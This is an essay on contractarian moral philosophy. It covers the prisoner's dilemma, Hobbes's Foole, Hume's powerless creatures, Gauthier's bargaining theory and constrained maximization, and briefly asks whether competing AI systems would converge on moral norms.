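# Morality as what competing agents would agree to, and who is left out of the agreement

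## Morality as an agreement among self-interested agents

Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those that self-interested agents would accept for their own advantage. Its classic statement is *Leviathan* (1651), by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and its most influential modern version is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A contractarian begins with people who need not care about each other. They would still prefer a society without robbery to one where everyone robs each other, so each has a reason to accept a rule against robbery as long as the rest accept it too. On this view, robbery is wrong because people have this reason to accept a rule against it, and the rule needs no further backing from God or an ideal of human nature.

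If this is right, competition among clever, self-interested agents could produce real moral norms without any of them having to care about others first. But some people have nothing to offer these agents and no way to threaten them, and it is hard to say why the agents would agree to protect such people.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a standard example of why self-interested agents need rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells one version of it with caps. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Suppose they have promised to swap, nobody will enforce the promise, and each must decide whether to hand over a cap without knowing what the other will do. Say that each values the cap already in hand at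 1/3 and the other cap at 2/3. The possible results are then:

| | Bill hands over his cap | Bill keeps his cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose hands over her cap** | 2/3 for each | Rose 0, Bill 1 |
| **Rose keeps her cap** | Rose 1, Bill 0 | 1/3 for each |

If Bill hands over his cap, Rose gets 2/3 by keeping her promise and 1 by cheating. If Bill cheats, she gets 0 by keeping her promise and 1/3 by cheating. So whatever Bill does, she gets more by cheating, and Bill can reason the same way about her. They both cheat and end up with 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each.

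Any game in which the payoffs fall in this order is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker about two prisoners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had studied the game in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not cheat every time. John Nash read a draft of their report and pointed out that this did not settle what is rational in a single round, since a player who will meet the same partner again has something to lose by cheating.

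Rose and Bill get stuck because mutual cheating is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. If Rose alone decides to be honest, she drops from 1/3 to 0.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual cheating is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal, since both Rose and Bill would do better if they both cooperated. Pareto-optimality rules out waste but still allows one side to take everything. The outcome in which Rose takes both caps is Pareto-optimal, because any improvement for Bill would leave her worse off.

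The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, which here is 1/3 each. The cooperative surplus is how much more the parties have in total if they cooperate than if they don't. Rose and Bill have 4/3 between them if they swap and 2/3 if they don't, so the surplus is 2/3. An even split seems obvious here because their positions are identical. In most real bargains the parties' positions differ, and a party who would do fairly well without a deal can hold out for more of the surplus. A bargaining solution is a rule for picking one division out of all those the parties could agree to, and theorists have proposed various such rules.

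Two simpler games show how much the power to refuse matters. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but the first player still has to consider what the second will accept. In the dictator game, one player splits the money and the other has no say, so a purely selfish first player keeps all of it.

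### Contractarians and contractualists

Contractarianism and contractualism are both views of morality as a kind of contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces contractarianism to Hobbes and contractualism to Immanuel Kant. Contractualism is the view that moral rules are those that can be justified to each person, where the parties already care about justifying themselves. Its leading modern defenders are John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon tests a principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it.

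Suppose someone asks why she should not rob a stranger. A contractarian answers that a rule against robbery is part of a deal that leaves her better off, and that other people won't include her in the deal unless she keeps to it. A contractualist answers that she could not justify the robbery to the stranger. This second answer assumes that she owes the stranger a justification, whereas the contractarian is trying to persuade someone who doesn't believe that yet.

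Rawls's best-known device is the veil of ignorance. He imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it, whether rich or poor, talented or not, so each has a reason to look after whoever ends up worst off. The people behind the veil can be perfectly self-interested, but Rawls is a contractualist because his reason for the veil is moral. He thinks nobody should get better terms through luck. Gauthier's bargainers, by contrast, know exactly who they are and what they bring.

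This leaves contractarians with a problem about where the bargaining starts. If they put no limits on the starting position, the strong can extract whatever their strength allows, and the outcome follows what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". If they limit the starting position for moral reasons, they have assumed some of the morality they meant to derive. Gauthier replies that self-interested bargainers would themselves insist on a fair starting point.

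Nobody ever signed any of these contracts. David Hume observed that even if people's ancestors had consented to one, that consent would not bind people today. Ronald Dworkin added in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. Contractarians mostly concede this and say that the imagined bargain is a thought experiment for working out what it is rational to do when other people are rational too. A person can see that a deal is good, and that it would be foolish to refuse it, without having signed it.

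A view of this kind is constructivist if it says that the agreement makes the norms true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that no normative facts exist independently of what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions. Someone could accept everything contractarians say about bargaining and still reject constructivism, by holding that robbery is wrong regardless of any agreement and that rational bargainers only recognize this. Game-theoretic constructivism holds that strategic interaction or bargaining creates moral norms, which do not exist apart from it.

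### Four steps in the convergence claim

The convergence claim is that competition among capable agents would lead them to the same moral norms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, applies a version of it to a future in which many AI systems compete and none dominates. A common fear, which Millidge takes from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, is that competition would strip away every value that does not help an agent grow or copy itself. Millidge replies that human values themselves came out of brutal competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and anger at cheats helps keep the cooperation going. A society of AI systems would probably invent something similar.

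Millidge says this requires agents to have roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, decent communication and a memory of who did what. They also can't be too good at calculating, because he sees "thou shalt not steal" as a shortcut for creatures who cannot work out, case by case, when stealing would pay. Agents who could work it out might still cooperate most of the time, but they wouldn't need the rule.

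The claim has four steps:

1. The agents would agree on rules.
2. They would keep the rules.
3. Competition would lead them there from many different starting points.
4. The result would deserve the name of morality.

Agents can fail to agree because no deal would benefit them both, as when one wants exactly what the other wants to prevent. They can also fail because they can't settle on one of many possible deals. Two bargainers who each insist on three quarters of a sum will both get nothing, even though many other splits would have left them both better off. Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that the bargainers are symmetrically placed, but John Thrasher argued in 2014 that contractarians are not entitled to that assumption.

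The philosopher Jean Hampton found a dilemma in Hobbes's account of why people would keep a contract. If people without a contract fight out of greed and fear, they will still be greedy and afraid after making one, and they will break it. If they fight because of the reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, that reasoning will still hold after they make the contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same difficulty threatens modern theories such as Gauthier's.

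The third step would fail if the outcome depended on where the agents began. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable rules, and competition between drivers won't bring Britain and France to the same one. Moral rules might be similar. Millidge also posted the talk on the forum LessWrong, as *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, and one reader there suggested that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from human ones as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. In a July 2025 talk titled *Can Goodness Compete*, Joe Carlsmith considered the gloomier possibility that good values are at an inherent disadvantage in competition, in which case agents who began with them would tend to lose out.

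Even if competing agents everywhere settled on the same stable rules, those rules might not be morality. Nicholas Southwood objected in 2010 that contractarianism gives a wrongdoer no reason to feel guilt, only a reason to be annoyed with himself for acting irrationally. Some of the LessWrong readers had a related complaint, that an ally who will turn on his friends as soon as friendship stops benefiting him was never really a friend. Defenders of Gauthier can answer that his bargain does take other people's interests into account, since nobody will agree to terms that ignore theirs. That seems a fair answer for everyone who gets to bargain, but it doesn't cover anyone else. One reader remarked that human cooperation arose among beings of similar power, and that humans' treatment of the other beings on the planet is not encouraging.

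### Hobbes's Foole

Hobbes himself presents a famous challenge to the second step in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan*. After defining injustice as the breaking of a covenant, or binding agreement, he introduces a character he calls the Foole, who has said in his heart that there is no such thing as justice.

Hobbes's Foole accepts that people make agreements and that breaking them can be called unjust. But he argues that each person is responsible for their own preservation and contentment, so reason tells them to do whatever serves those ends, whether that means keeping an agreement or breaking it. When breaking it serves them, he considers injustice reasonable, especially if the gain is large enough to put the winner beyond other people's power, as when a man gets a kingdom by treachery.

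Hobbes first sets aside promises that neither side has any assurance the other will keep, since he does not count those as valid covenants. The hard case is one in which the other party has already performed, or in which some power can compel performance. In the caps example, Bill has handed his over, and Rose now has both.

Hobbes then gives two reasons why she should keep her word. First, an act should be judged by what the agent could foresee, so a gamble that would normally ruin a person is not wise just because it happens to succeed. Second, nobody can survive alone in a world without a common power, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his word to his allies shows that he thinks it reasonable to do so. They will keep him only if they misjudge him, and he cannot sensibly rely on that for his survival.

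This reply is stronger than it might look. Rose gains 1/3 by cheating Bill. If he finds out and never swaps with her again, she loses 1/3 for each later swap they would have made. If they would have made *n* more swaps, and the chance that he finds out is *p*, cheating him once leaves her better off only when *p* × *n* is less than 1. With ten swaps to come, the chance of discovery would have to be under one in ten.

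But sometimes it is under one in ten, and sometimes there are no swaps to come. Hobbes's reply shows that cheating is usually imprudent, which is consistent with the Foole's claim that it is sometimes prudent. Hume later described a similar character, the "sensible knave", who thinks he can add to his fortune by an injustice that does no great damage to society. Robert Sugden (2019) points out in *Hume's Theory of Justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that Hume does not contradict the knave. Gauthier takes up the Foole's question and tries to show that a person disposed to keep fair agreements will do better than one who always looks for the best result.

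Hobbes's reply to the Foole is weakest when the prize is a kingdom, because a man who has seized one may no longer need the allies he betrayed. Hobbes says that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that others would learn from its success to try the same thing. Whether that is true depends on how evenly matched people are. Hobbes thought they were very evenly matched. He wrote that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. To those who doubted this, he replied that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace has to treat them as equals whether they are or not.

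### Hume's powerless creatures

A century later, Hume asked what would happen if the parties were not evenly matched at all. He raised the question in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he argues that justice exists only because it is useful. He makes the case by imagining conditions in which it would be useless. Nobody would bother with property if nature supplied everything without limit, or need promises if everyone cared as much for others as for themselves. In a shipwreck or a famine, people would grab what they needed to survive, and nobody would blame them.

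Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could not resist humans or make them "feel the effects of their resentment", however badly humans provoked them. He concludes that the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them". They could own nothing and would have to immediately give up whatever humans wanted. Human kindness would be their only protection.

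The creatures are in the position of the second player in the dictator game. They can't refuse a deal or make anyone regret not having one. They are rational enough to understand an agreement and keep it, but this doesn't help them, because the stronger party can already take whatever they would have offered.

Hume thinks humans have a real obligation to give the creatures "gentle usage", and Sugden argues that he did not regard obligations of humanity as weaker than those of justice. But the two kinds of obligation have different sources. Humans owe the creatures gentleness because humans are capable of sympathy, so a contractarian who starts from agents without any sympathy cannot appeal to this obligation.

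Hume thought the case was real, and wrote that this is "plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals". He said Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position toward the native peoples of the Americas, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he said, men had reduced women to a similar slavery, though he thought women could commonly win a share of the rights of society. The example of the Americas is the most troubling, because the Europeans were wrong about the people they were dealing with, and a theory that ties justice to power gives the powerful a motive to underrate others in this way.

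The general worry, which philosophers now call the vulnerability objection, is that if justice is a set of rules for mutual advantage, nobody owes justice to people who can neither contribute nor threaten. Gauthier accepted much of this, writing in a passage Sugden quotes that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Even Rawls, who was no contractarian, set aside permanent disabilities so severe that they prevent people from cooperating in the usual way, and said no account of justice should be expected to cover every case of right and wrong.

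The first half of the cases below concerns the Foole and whether competing agents would agree on common rules and keep them when they could gain by cheating. The second half concerns Hume's creatures and those in the most similar position, including some disabled people, animals, minds that produce nothing, and humans who have to deal with much stronger AI systems.

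## Gauthier's bargain and its starting point

Gauthier has to work out what self-interested people would agree to before he asks whether they would keep the agreement. He starts with a situation in which they wouldn't need to agree on any moral rules.

### A market with no need for morality

Adam Smith wrote that a man who intends only his own gain is often led "by an invisible hand" to benefit society as well. In *No Need for Morality* (1982), Gauthier calls morality a "Visible Foot" that kicks people back into line when their own gain conflicts with mutual benefit. In a perfectly competitive market the two never conflict, so morality isn't needed.

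Such a market has to meet strict conditions. Each person owns certain things, including their own labour, and may use or trade them freely. Goods are private, meaning that once one person eats a piece of bread, nobody else can. Traders don't care how well their partners do, and no single trader can change the prices. There are also no externalities, which are effects of a transaction on people who had no part in it or didn't want it. Economists can prove that if everyone in this market does what is best for themselves, the result is Pareto-optimal, so Rose and Bill's problem with the caps cannot arise.

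Real markets often don't meet these conditions. Shipowners who build a lighthouse can't charge the other ships that steer by it, so too few lighthouses get built. A factory owner who can release smoke for free will release too much, because most of the harm falls on other people. In such cases, people would do better by agreeing on a joint plan than by acting alone, and Gauthier sees morality as arising from these market failures.

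This leaves him with two problems. People who want a joint plan have to agree on how to divide what it produces. Even a perfect market presupposes that people are entitled to what they own when trading starts, although some may have stolen it.

### Dividing the gains

Gauthier describes the choice of a joint plan as a bargain in two stages. First, each party claims the most they could get from cooperation without leaving anyone else worse off than if there were no deal. These claims usually add up to more than there is, so the parties then have to make concessions. Gauthier argues that rational bargainers would follow a principle he calls minimax relative concession. They would choose the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, where

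relative concession = (claim − payoff) ÷ (claim − disagreement payoff).

Someone who gets their whole claim has a relative concession of 0, and someone who gains nothing from the deal has a relative concession of 1.

Suppose Rose and Bill are thinking of starting a business together. If they can't agree on terms, each gets 0. If they can, they may choose any payoffs *x* for Rose and *y* for Bill such that *x* + 2*y* ≤ 100 and *y* ≤ 40. Each extra unit for Bill lowers the most Rose can get by two. Each of them claims the most they could get, so Rose claims 100 and Bill claims 40.

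If Rose proposes 70 for herself and 15 for Bill, she concedes 30% of her claim and he concedes 62.5% of his. Gauthier adopts the economist Frederik Zeuthen's idea that whoever has made the smaller relative concession has to give way next, so Rose must offer more. They stop when their relative concessions are equal, that is, when *x*/100 = *y*/40. Since *x* + 2*y* = 100, Rose gets about 55.6 and Bill about 22.2. Each has conceded four ninths of their claim, and any other division would make one of them concede more.

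A person who concedes four ninths of a claim keeps five ninths of it, so minimizing the largest relative concession also maximizes the smallest relative gain. Gauthier calls this form of his principle maximin relative benefit and regards it as a principle of fairness. He concludes that "rational bargaining and justice coincide". For two parties, his rule gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975.

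Gauthier's rule has two well-known rivals. The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here it gives Rose 50 and Bill 25, for a product of 1,250, compared with about 1,235 under Gauthier's rule. The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain, about 33.3 each.

The egalitarian solution makes sense only if one unit for Rose is worth as much as one unit for Bill, and Gauthier doesn't want to assume that such comparisons are possible. If someone measured Bill's payoffs in units half the size, an equal division would give Rose 50 of her units and Bill 50 of his new ones, which equal 25 of his old ones. The other two rules would give the same result in either unit.

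### The Lockean proviso

All three rules measure gains from the disagreement point, so a party who can move that point can get a better deal. Suppose Rose can secure 20 for herself by force if the talks fail, while Bill would still get 0. Under Gauthier's rule she now gets 60 and he gets 20, a shift in her favour even though she hasn't made the business any more productive.

Force would usually leave Bill worse off too. In one case in the table, Rose's use of force lowers his payoff to −10, and in another she threatens something that would hurt them both. Each cell gives Rose's payoff and then Bill's.

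| If there is no deal | Gauthier's rule | Nash solution | Egalitarian solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No force: 0, 0 | 55.6, 22.2 | 50, 25 | 33.3, 33.3 |
| Rose gains by force: 20, 0 | 60, 20 | 60, 20 | 46.7, 26.7 |
| Rose gains and Bill is hurt: 20, −10 | 70, 15 | 70, 15 | 53.3, 23.3 |
| Rose's threat hurts both: −10, −20 | 73.3, 13.3 | 65, 17.5 | 40, 30 |

In every column, Bill does worse when Rose can use force or threats. Even the egalitarian solution doesn't protect him, because it gives the parties equal gains from whatever starting point Rose has created. The last row is especially strange because carrying out the threat would leave Rose 10 worse off, yet under Gauthier's rule she gains almost 18 from being able to make it.

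The formula also doesn't account for how Rose got her advantage. Suppose she would have 20 without a deal because she is good at growing vegetables. The figures are the same as in the second row, and Gauthier would accept 60 for her and 20 for Bill as fair. He needs another principle to rule out the same division when she gets her 20 by force.

That principle is the Lockean proviso, under which no one may better their position by worsening another's before the bargain begins. Gauthier adapts it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who said that anyone taking things from nature must leave "enough, and as good" for others. The proviso determines what each person may bring to the market or the bargain, and Gauthier derives rights to one's own body and property from it.

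Gauthier contrasts this with two other starting points. The economist James Buchanan began from what people would have if everyone did what suited them, which could include robbing each other. John Harsanyi, another economist, began from the threat point, where each side does whatever would most strengthen its bargaining position, even if it loses something by doing so. Gauthier rejects both because they let people profit from taking advantage of others.

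The proviso compares a person's situation with what it would have been without the other party. Suppose Rose and Bill are stranded on an island and she picks all the fruit. Bill may go hungry, but she has only what she would have had without him, so she hasn't bettered herself at his expense. She would be bettering herself at his expense if she beat him until he dug a garden for her.

Joe Carlsmith points out that this baseline can give odd results. Suppose the island would have grown twice as much fruit if Rose had been alone on it. The proviso lets people worsen another's position to avoid worsening their own, so it may let Rose make Bill work until she has as much as she would have had without him.

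In setting the starting point, Gauthier also assumes that the bargainers take no interest in each other's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Hubin objected in 1991 that real people do care about others and so may not comply with a bargain that ignores this. But Susan Dimock warned in 1999 that if such feelings counted in the bargain, others could exploit the people who had them. She thought women would be especially vulnerable, since most cultures train girls to put other people's well-being first. If Bill were fond of Rose, he might settle for 10, and it's hard to see why his kindness should entitle him to less.

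### Does rationality single out one division?

Gauthier wants to derive fair terms from rationality, so it matters whether rational people could accept different terms. The limit of 40 on Bill's payoff is a good test, because it changes the result of Gauthier's rule even though none of the three rules gives Bill that much when nobody uses force. Without the limit, Bill could claim 50, and Gauthier's rule would give Rose 50 and Bill 25, the same as the Nash solution. With the limit, Bill gets only 22.2.

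Nash assumed that removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen should leave the result unchanged. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this with the assumption that a party shouldn't end up worse off when the range of possible deals expands in its favour. Both assumptions sound reasonable, and rejecting either one isn't obviously irrational.

The economist Barry Nalebuff (2019) found a further problem with Nash's assumptions. They give different answers depending on whether the parties think about gains over having no deal or sacrifices from an ideal. Nalebuff looked for rules that avoid this. On his assumptions, any such rule must fall between giving both parties the same relative gain, as Gauthier does, and maximizing the sum of their relative gains. For Rose and Bill, maximizing the sum would give her 20 and him 40, so Bill could still get anything from 22.2 to 40.

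John Thrasher's objection goes deeper because it concerns symmetry, an assumption that Gauthier and Nash share. Symmetry is the requirement that if a bargaining problem looks the same from both sides, both sides should get the same payoff. Suppose Rose and Bill have to divide 100 units and nothing distinguishes their positions. Each writes down a demand, and they get what they asked for only if the demands add up to 100 or less. If Rose expects Bill to demand 80, her best reply is to demand 20, and if he expects her to demand 20, his best reply is to demand 80. These demands form a Nash equilibrium, as do 50 and 50. Thrasher concludes that symmetry is a substantive constraint that doesn't follow from rationality. Contractarians who assume it are already assuming some of the fairness they hoped to derive.

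In 2015 Johanna Thoma replied that contractarians can derive symmetry without any moral assumptions if they are clear about which question they are asking. On her reading, Gauthier doesn't impose a fixed procedure on his bargainers, such as a single round of written demands, but leaves them free to choose how to bargain. This answers part of Thrasher's case, since an unequal result may depend on a procedure that one side would have refused. But Thoma grants that she hasn't shown that the bargainers' expectations could converge on only one division. All three solutions in the table also satisfy symmetry, so even a complete defence of symmetry wouldn't settle which one Rose and Bill should use.

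In *Contractarianism: Morality, Rationality, and the Context of Choice*, Michael Moehler concedes that rational choice theory alone supports several bargaining principles and can't necessarily decide among them. He thinks contractarians should never have claimed to rely on it alone. His own theory adds Hobbes's assumptions that people are roughly equal by nature and want lasting peace above all. It applies only to conflicts that people haven't managed to settle through shared morality or other peaceful means.

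Moehler's bargainers don't know how strong they will be in future conflicts, so each must expect to be the weaker party sometimes. He argues that they would first secure everyone's basic needs, if there is enough to do so, and then apply the Nash solution to the rest. If Rose and Bill each need 20 to live, the bargain starts from 20 each and ends with 40 for her and 30 for him. The ordinary Nash solution would give them 50 and 25, which also covers their needs. Moehler still insists on starting from basic needs, because otherwise the weakest people might get just enough to survive and no share in the further benefits of peace.

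This gives the weak more than Gauthier does, which would understandably appeal to someone unsure of their own strength. But the appeal depends on that uncertainty, because a person who knows she will always be stronger has much less reason to guarantee anyone else's needs. Moehler assumes rough equality and says that his theory doesn't have to justify this assumption.

Gauthier himself changed his mind twice. By 1993 he had given up his original rule in favour of the Nash solution. Then, in a 2013 article called "Twenty-Five On", he stopped treating the problem as a bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replaced the bargainers with rational cooperators, who look for a Pareto-optimal outcome because they don't want to leave any of the benefits of cooperation unused. They choose among such outcomes by a principle he calls maximin proportionate gain. Each party's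 proportionate gain is

(payoff − cooperative minimum) ÷ (cooperative maximum − cooperative minimum),

where the minimum gives that party none of the benefits of cooperation and the maximum gives that party all of them. The best outcome makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible.

Rose and Bill each have a minimum of 0, and their maximums are 100 and 40, so Rose should again get about 55.6 and Bill about 22.2. Over the years, Gauthier's view of what Rose should get in this same case went from 55.6 to 50 and back.

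His reasons did change. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Rational Deliberation*, his selected writings, quotes his later view that the orthodox theory of rational choice is "mistaken" and should be replaced by one based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation. If he is right, he no longer has to show that people would reach fair terms by each trying to get the most for themselves. But the original project was meant to persuade people who accept the orthodox theory, and the Foole can say that he isn't a rational cooperator.

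For the convergence claim, this means rational agents who want to cooperate could still end up with different rules for sharing the gains. They would agree that some division is better than none, but which one they chose might depend on custom or on what they happened to expect of each other.

### Would an egoist accept the proviso?

Rawls refused to count division by threat advantage as justice. A hard-headed contractarian might answer that a morality meant to benefit everyone who accepts it has to reflect what people could get without it, because otherwise the strong would have no reason to join.

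Gauthier takes a middle position, excluding advantages that come from force but keeping those that come from talent or from property acquired without breaching the proviso. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls came to measure mutual advantage from a benchmark of equal division. Rawls thought that a benchmark of people's present situations could carry over large inequalities that were partly due to luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is a fine line between agreeing to bad terms under threat of violence and agreeing to them under threat of poverty. If Bill will starve without a deal and Rose did nothing to cause this, the proviso does not protect him.

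Rawls can defend his benchmark on moral grounds, but Gauthier has to give Rose a selfish reason to accept the proviso. His main argument is that other people will refuse to deal with her if she doesn't. He thinks it rational to adopt what he calls narrow compliance, a disposition to cooperate only on terms that are close to fair.

The third row of the table shows how this could work. Rose can get 20 by force and leave Bill at −10, and she offers a deal that gives her 70 and him 15. If Bill refuses, he loses 25 and she loses 50 compared with the deal. But if she knows in advance that he will refuse any deal based on force, her best option is to offer him about 22.2, which leaves her with 55.6 instead of 20. Bill therefore does better if he is known to turn down coerced terms, even if he doesn't care about justice.

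But Carlsmith argues that Rose can do the same thing. She can commit herself to refusing anything under 70. If Bill believes her, he will do better to accept 15 than to end up at −10. If they both commit themselves, there is no deal and both lose. Gauthier would have to show that Bill's commitment is rational and Rose's isn't, and Carlsmith doesn't find a convincing argument for this in Gauthier. I can't just call Rose's commitment unfair, because the proviso was supposed to explain why it is unfair.

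Gauthier's second argument is that deals based on force don't last. In his story, masters stop beating their slaves in return for willing service. Both sides seem to gain, since the slaves avoid the beatings and the masters no longer have to give them. But once the masters have given up their power, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving. In the same way, Bill might accept 15 while Rose can still hurt him, then ask for new terms as soon as she can't.

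This gives Rose a good reason not to disarm, but no reason to be fair. If she can easily keep her weapons, the unfair deal may last as long as she does. Gauthier recognizes that cooperation without the proviso can rest on ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology. He says these undermine the equal rationality that an impartial morality depends on.

Threats that would hurt both sides if carried out raise a separate difficulty. Gauthier says that a rational person wouldn't carry out such a threat once the talks had failed, so the other side can ignore it. Carlsmith finds this odd, because Gauthier's answer to the Foole relies on people being able to commit to acts that are against their interests at the time. Someone who can bind herself to keep a promise against her interests can presumably bind herself to carry out a threat against her interests too. Carlsmith prefers another of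 Gauthier's reasons, that threats are wasteful and both sides might do better if neither could make them. That is plausible when each side has about as much to fear as the other, but it gives Rose no reason to give up threats if Bill can't threaten her back.

Dworkin's objection to hypothetical agreements applies here too, since Rose and Bill never held this fair bargaining session. In 2013 Gauthier answered that following the terms people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith agrees that this is an attractive ideal, but an egoist needn't share it.

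Bill's refusal is most effective when Rose needs his cooperation. If she could get 60 by force, she would turn down a fair deal worth 55.6, and by insisting on the proviso he would only lose whatever she might otherwise have offered. Gauthier accepts this. He distinguishes compliance with fair terms from acquiescence in unfair ones, and he thinks it may be rational for a weaker party who can't get fair terms to acquiesce. He admits that people with better technology will often be able to impose unfair terms, and that his case for the proviso assumes an equality that their technology removes.

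## Why a self-interested agent would keep the agreement

Suppose Rose and Bill have agreed on fair terms and promised to swap caps. Rose still has the same reason to cheat as she had before they talked. In the sixth chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) answers Hobbes's Foole by asking first what kind of person it is in one's interest to be, and then what it is in one's interest to do.

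### Two dispositions

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for himself. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with others who share this disposition, even when she would gain more by cheating, but not with people she knows to be cheats. She cooperates only on terms that are close to fair, and only if she expects to do better that way than if everyone acted alone.

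A constrained maximizer differs from someone who behaves well to protect his reputation. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that both may play tit-for-tat in a series of prisoner's dilemmas, copying the partner's last move. In the final round, when reputation no longer matters, the person protecting his reputation defects, but the constrained maximizer still cooperates if she expects her partner to be one too.

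Rose's reward for keeping agreements comes from the deals other people offer her. If Bill could see her disposition perfectly, he would swap with her if she were a constrained maximizer, giving her 2/3, and refuse if she weren't, leaving her with 1/3. She couldn't get the payoff of 1 for cheating, because nobody would give her a cap. If Bill couldn't see her disposition at all, she would do best by pretending to be honest. Gauthier thinks real people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

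### How well people have to read each other

Whether constraint pays therefore depends on how often people read each other correctly. Suppose people meet at random, and let

- *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population,
- *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and swap,
- *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one fools and exploits her.

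In every other meeting, both sides keep their caps and get 1/3.

A constrained maximizer meets and recognizes one of her own kind with probability *rp*, which gains her 1/3. A cheat exploits her with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, which costs her 1/3. A straightforward maximizer exploits someone with probability *rq*, which gains him 2/3. Their expected payoffs are

constrained: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

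straightforward: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The first is larger when *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 |
| 3 in 4 | 7/3 |
| Nearly everyone | 2 |

Gauthier reaches the same condition and gives an example in which half the population are constrained maximizers. They cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with each other and avoid exploitation in four fifths of their meetings with straightforward maximizers. So *p* is 2/3, *q* is 1/5 and *p*/*q* is 10/3, which is just enough to meet the condition. A constrained maximizer can expect about 0.411, only slightly more than a straightforward maximizer's 0.400.

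If *p* and *q* stay at these values, constraint is the better strategy only when more than three sevenths of the population practise it. Cheats have a reason to reform above that level, and honest people have a reason to start cheating below it. Gauthier accepts this. "In a world of Fooles it would not pay to be a constrained maximizer", he writes in a passage quoted in Sugden's *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. Sugden notes that Gauthier relies on informal speculation about how translucent people are and how many of them are constrained maximizers. Two societies equally good at reading character could end up in opposite states because one started with more honest people, which is a problem for the convergence claim.

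The formula also treats everyone else's disposition as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument works only for one rational person entering a population of simple rule-followers. Suppose instead that Rose and Bill both choose their dispositions. If he chooses constraint, she does better to choose it too, as long as *p* is more than twice *q*. If he chooses to be a straightforward maximizer, she should do the same, because constraint would only expose her to exploitation. Both pairs of choices are Nash equilibria, so Rose needs some reason beyond Bill's rationality to expect constraint from him.

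Gauthier's argument also depends on people being able to exclude cheats. This is easy with caps but not with his lighthouse, where a shipowner who refuses to pay may lose nothing even if others recognize him as a cheat. Someone also has to build the lighthouse before anyone can benefit. Eroğlu (2026), in *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization*, argues that going first can be a rational strategy when no central body allocates resources, and that those who benefit should then constrain themselves to keep the cooperation going. This helps only if the builder has reason to expect them to do so.

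### Acting on a disposition worth having

Suppose *p* and *q* are favourable, Rose has become a constrained maximizer, and Bill has read her correctly and handed over his cap. Rose has already gained everything she could from her disposition, and she would now do better to keep both caps. Gauthier says it is rational for her to hand hers over because it was rational to become the kind of person who would. Many critics reject this step.

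In Carlsmith's example, an eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will make you inclined, for the next four hours, to tear out some of your hair whenever you hear an enthusiastic "Eureka!" You press it and take the money home, and then your roommate shouts the word. It was worth acquiring the inclination, but Carlsmith leans towards thinking that it wouldn't be rational to act on it.

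In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), the philosopher Derek Parfit, who raised this objection early on, imagines two people on a desert island who can each tell what the other is disposed to do. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim's best defence is to become someone who ignores threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. But if the bomber mistakenly threatens him anyway, he will die if he ignores the threat. Parfit concludes that acting on a disposition can be irrational even when it is the best one to have.

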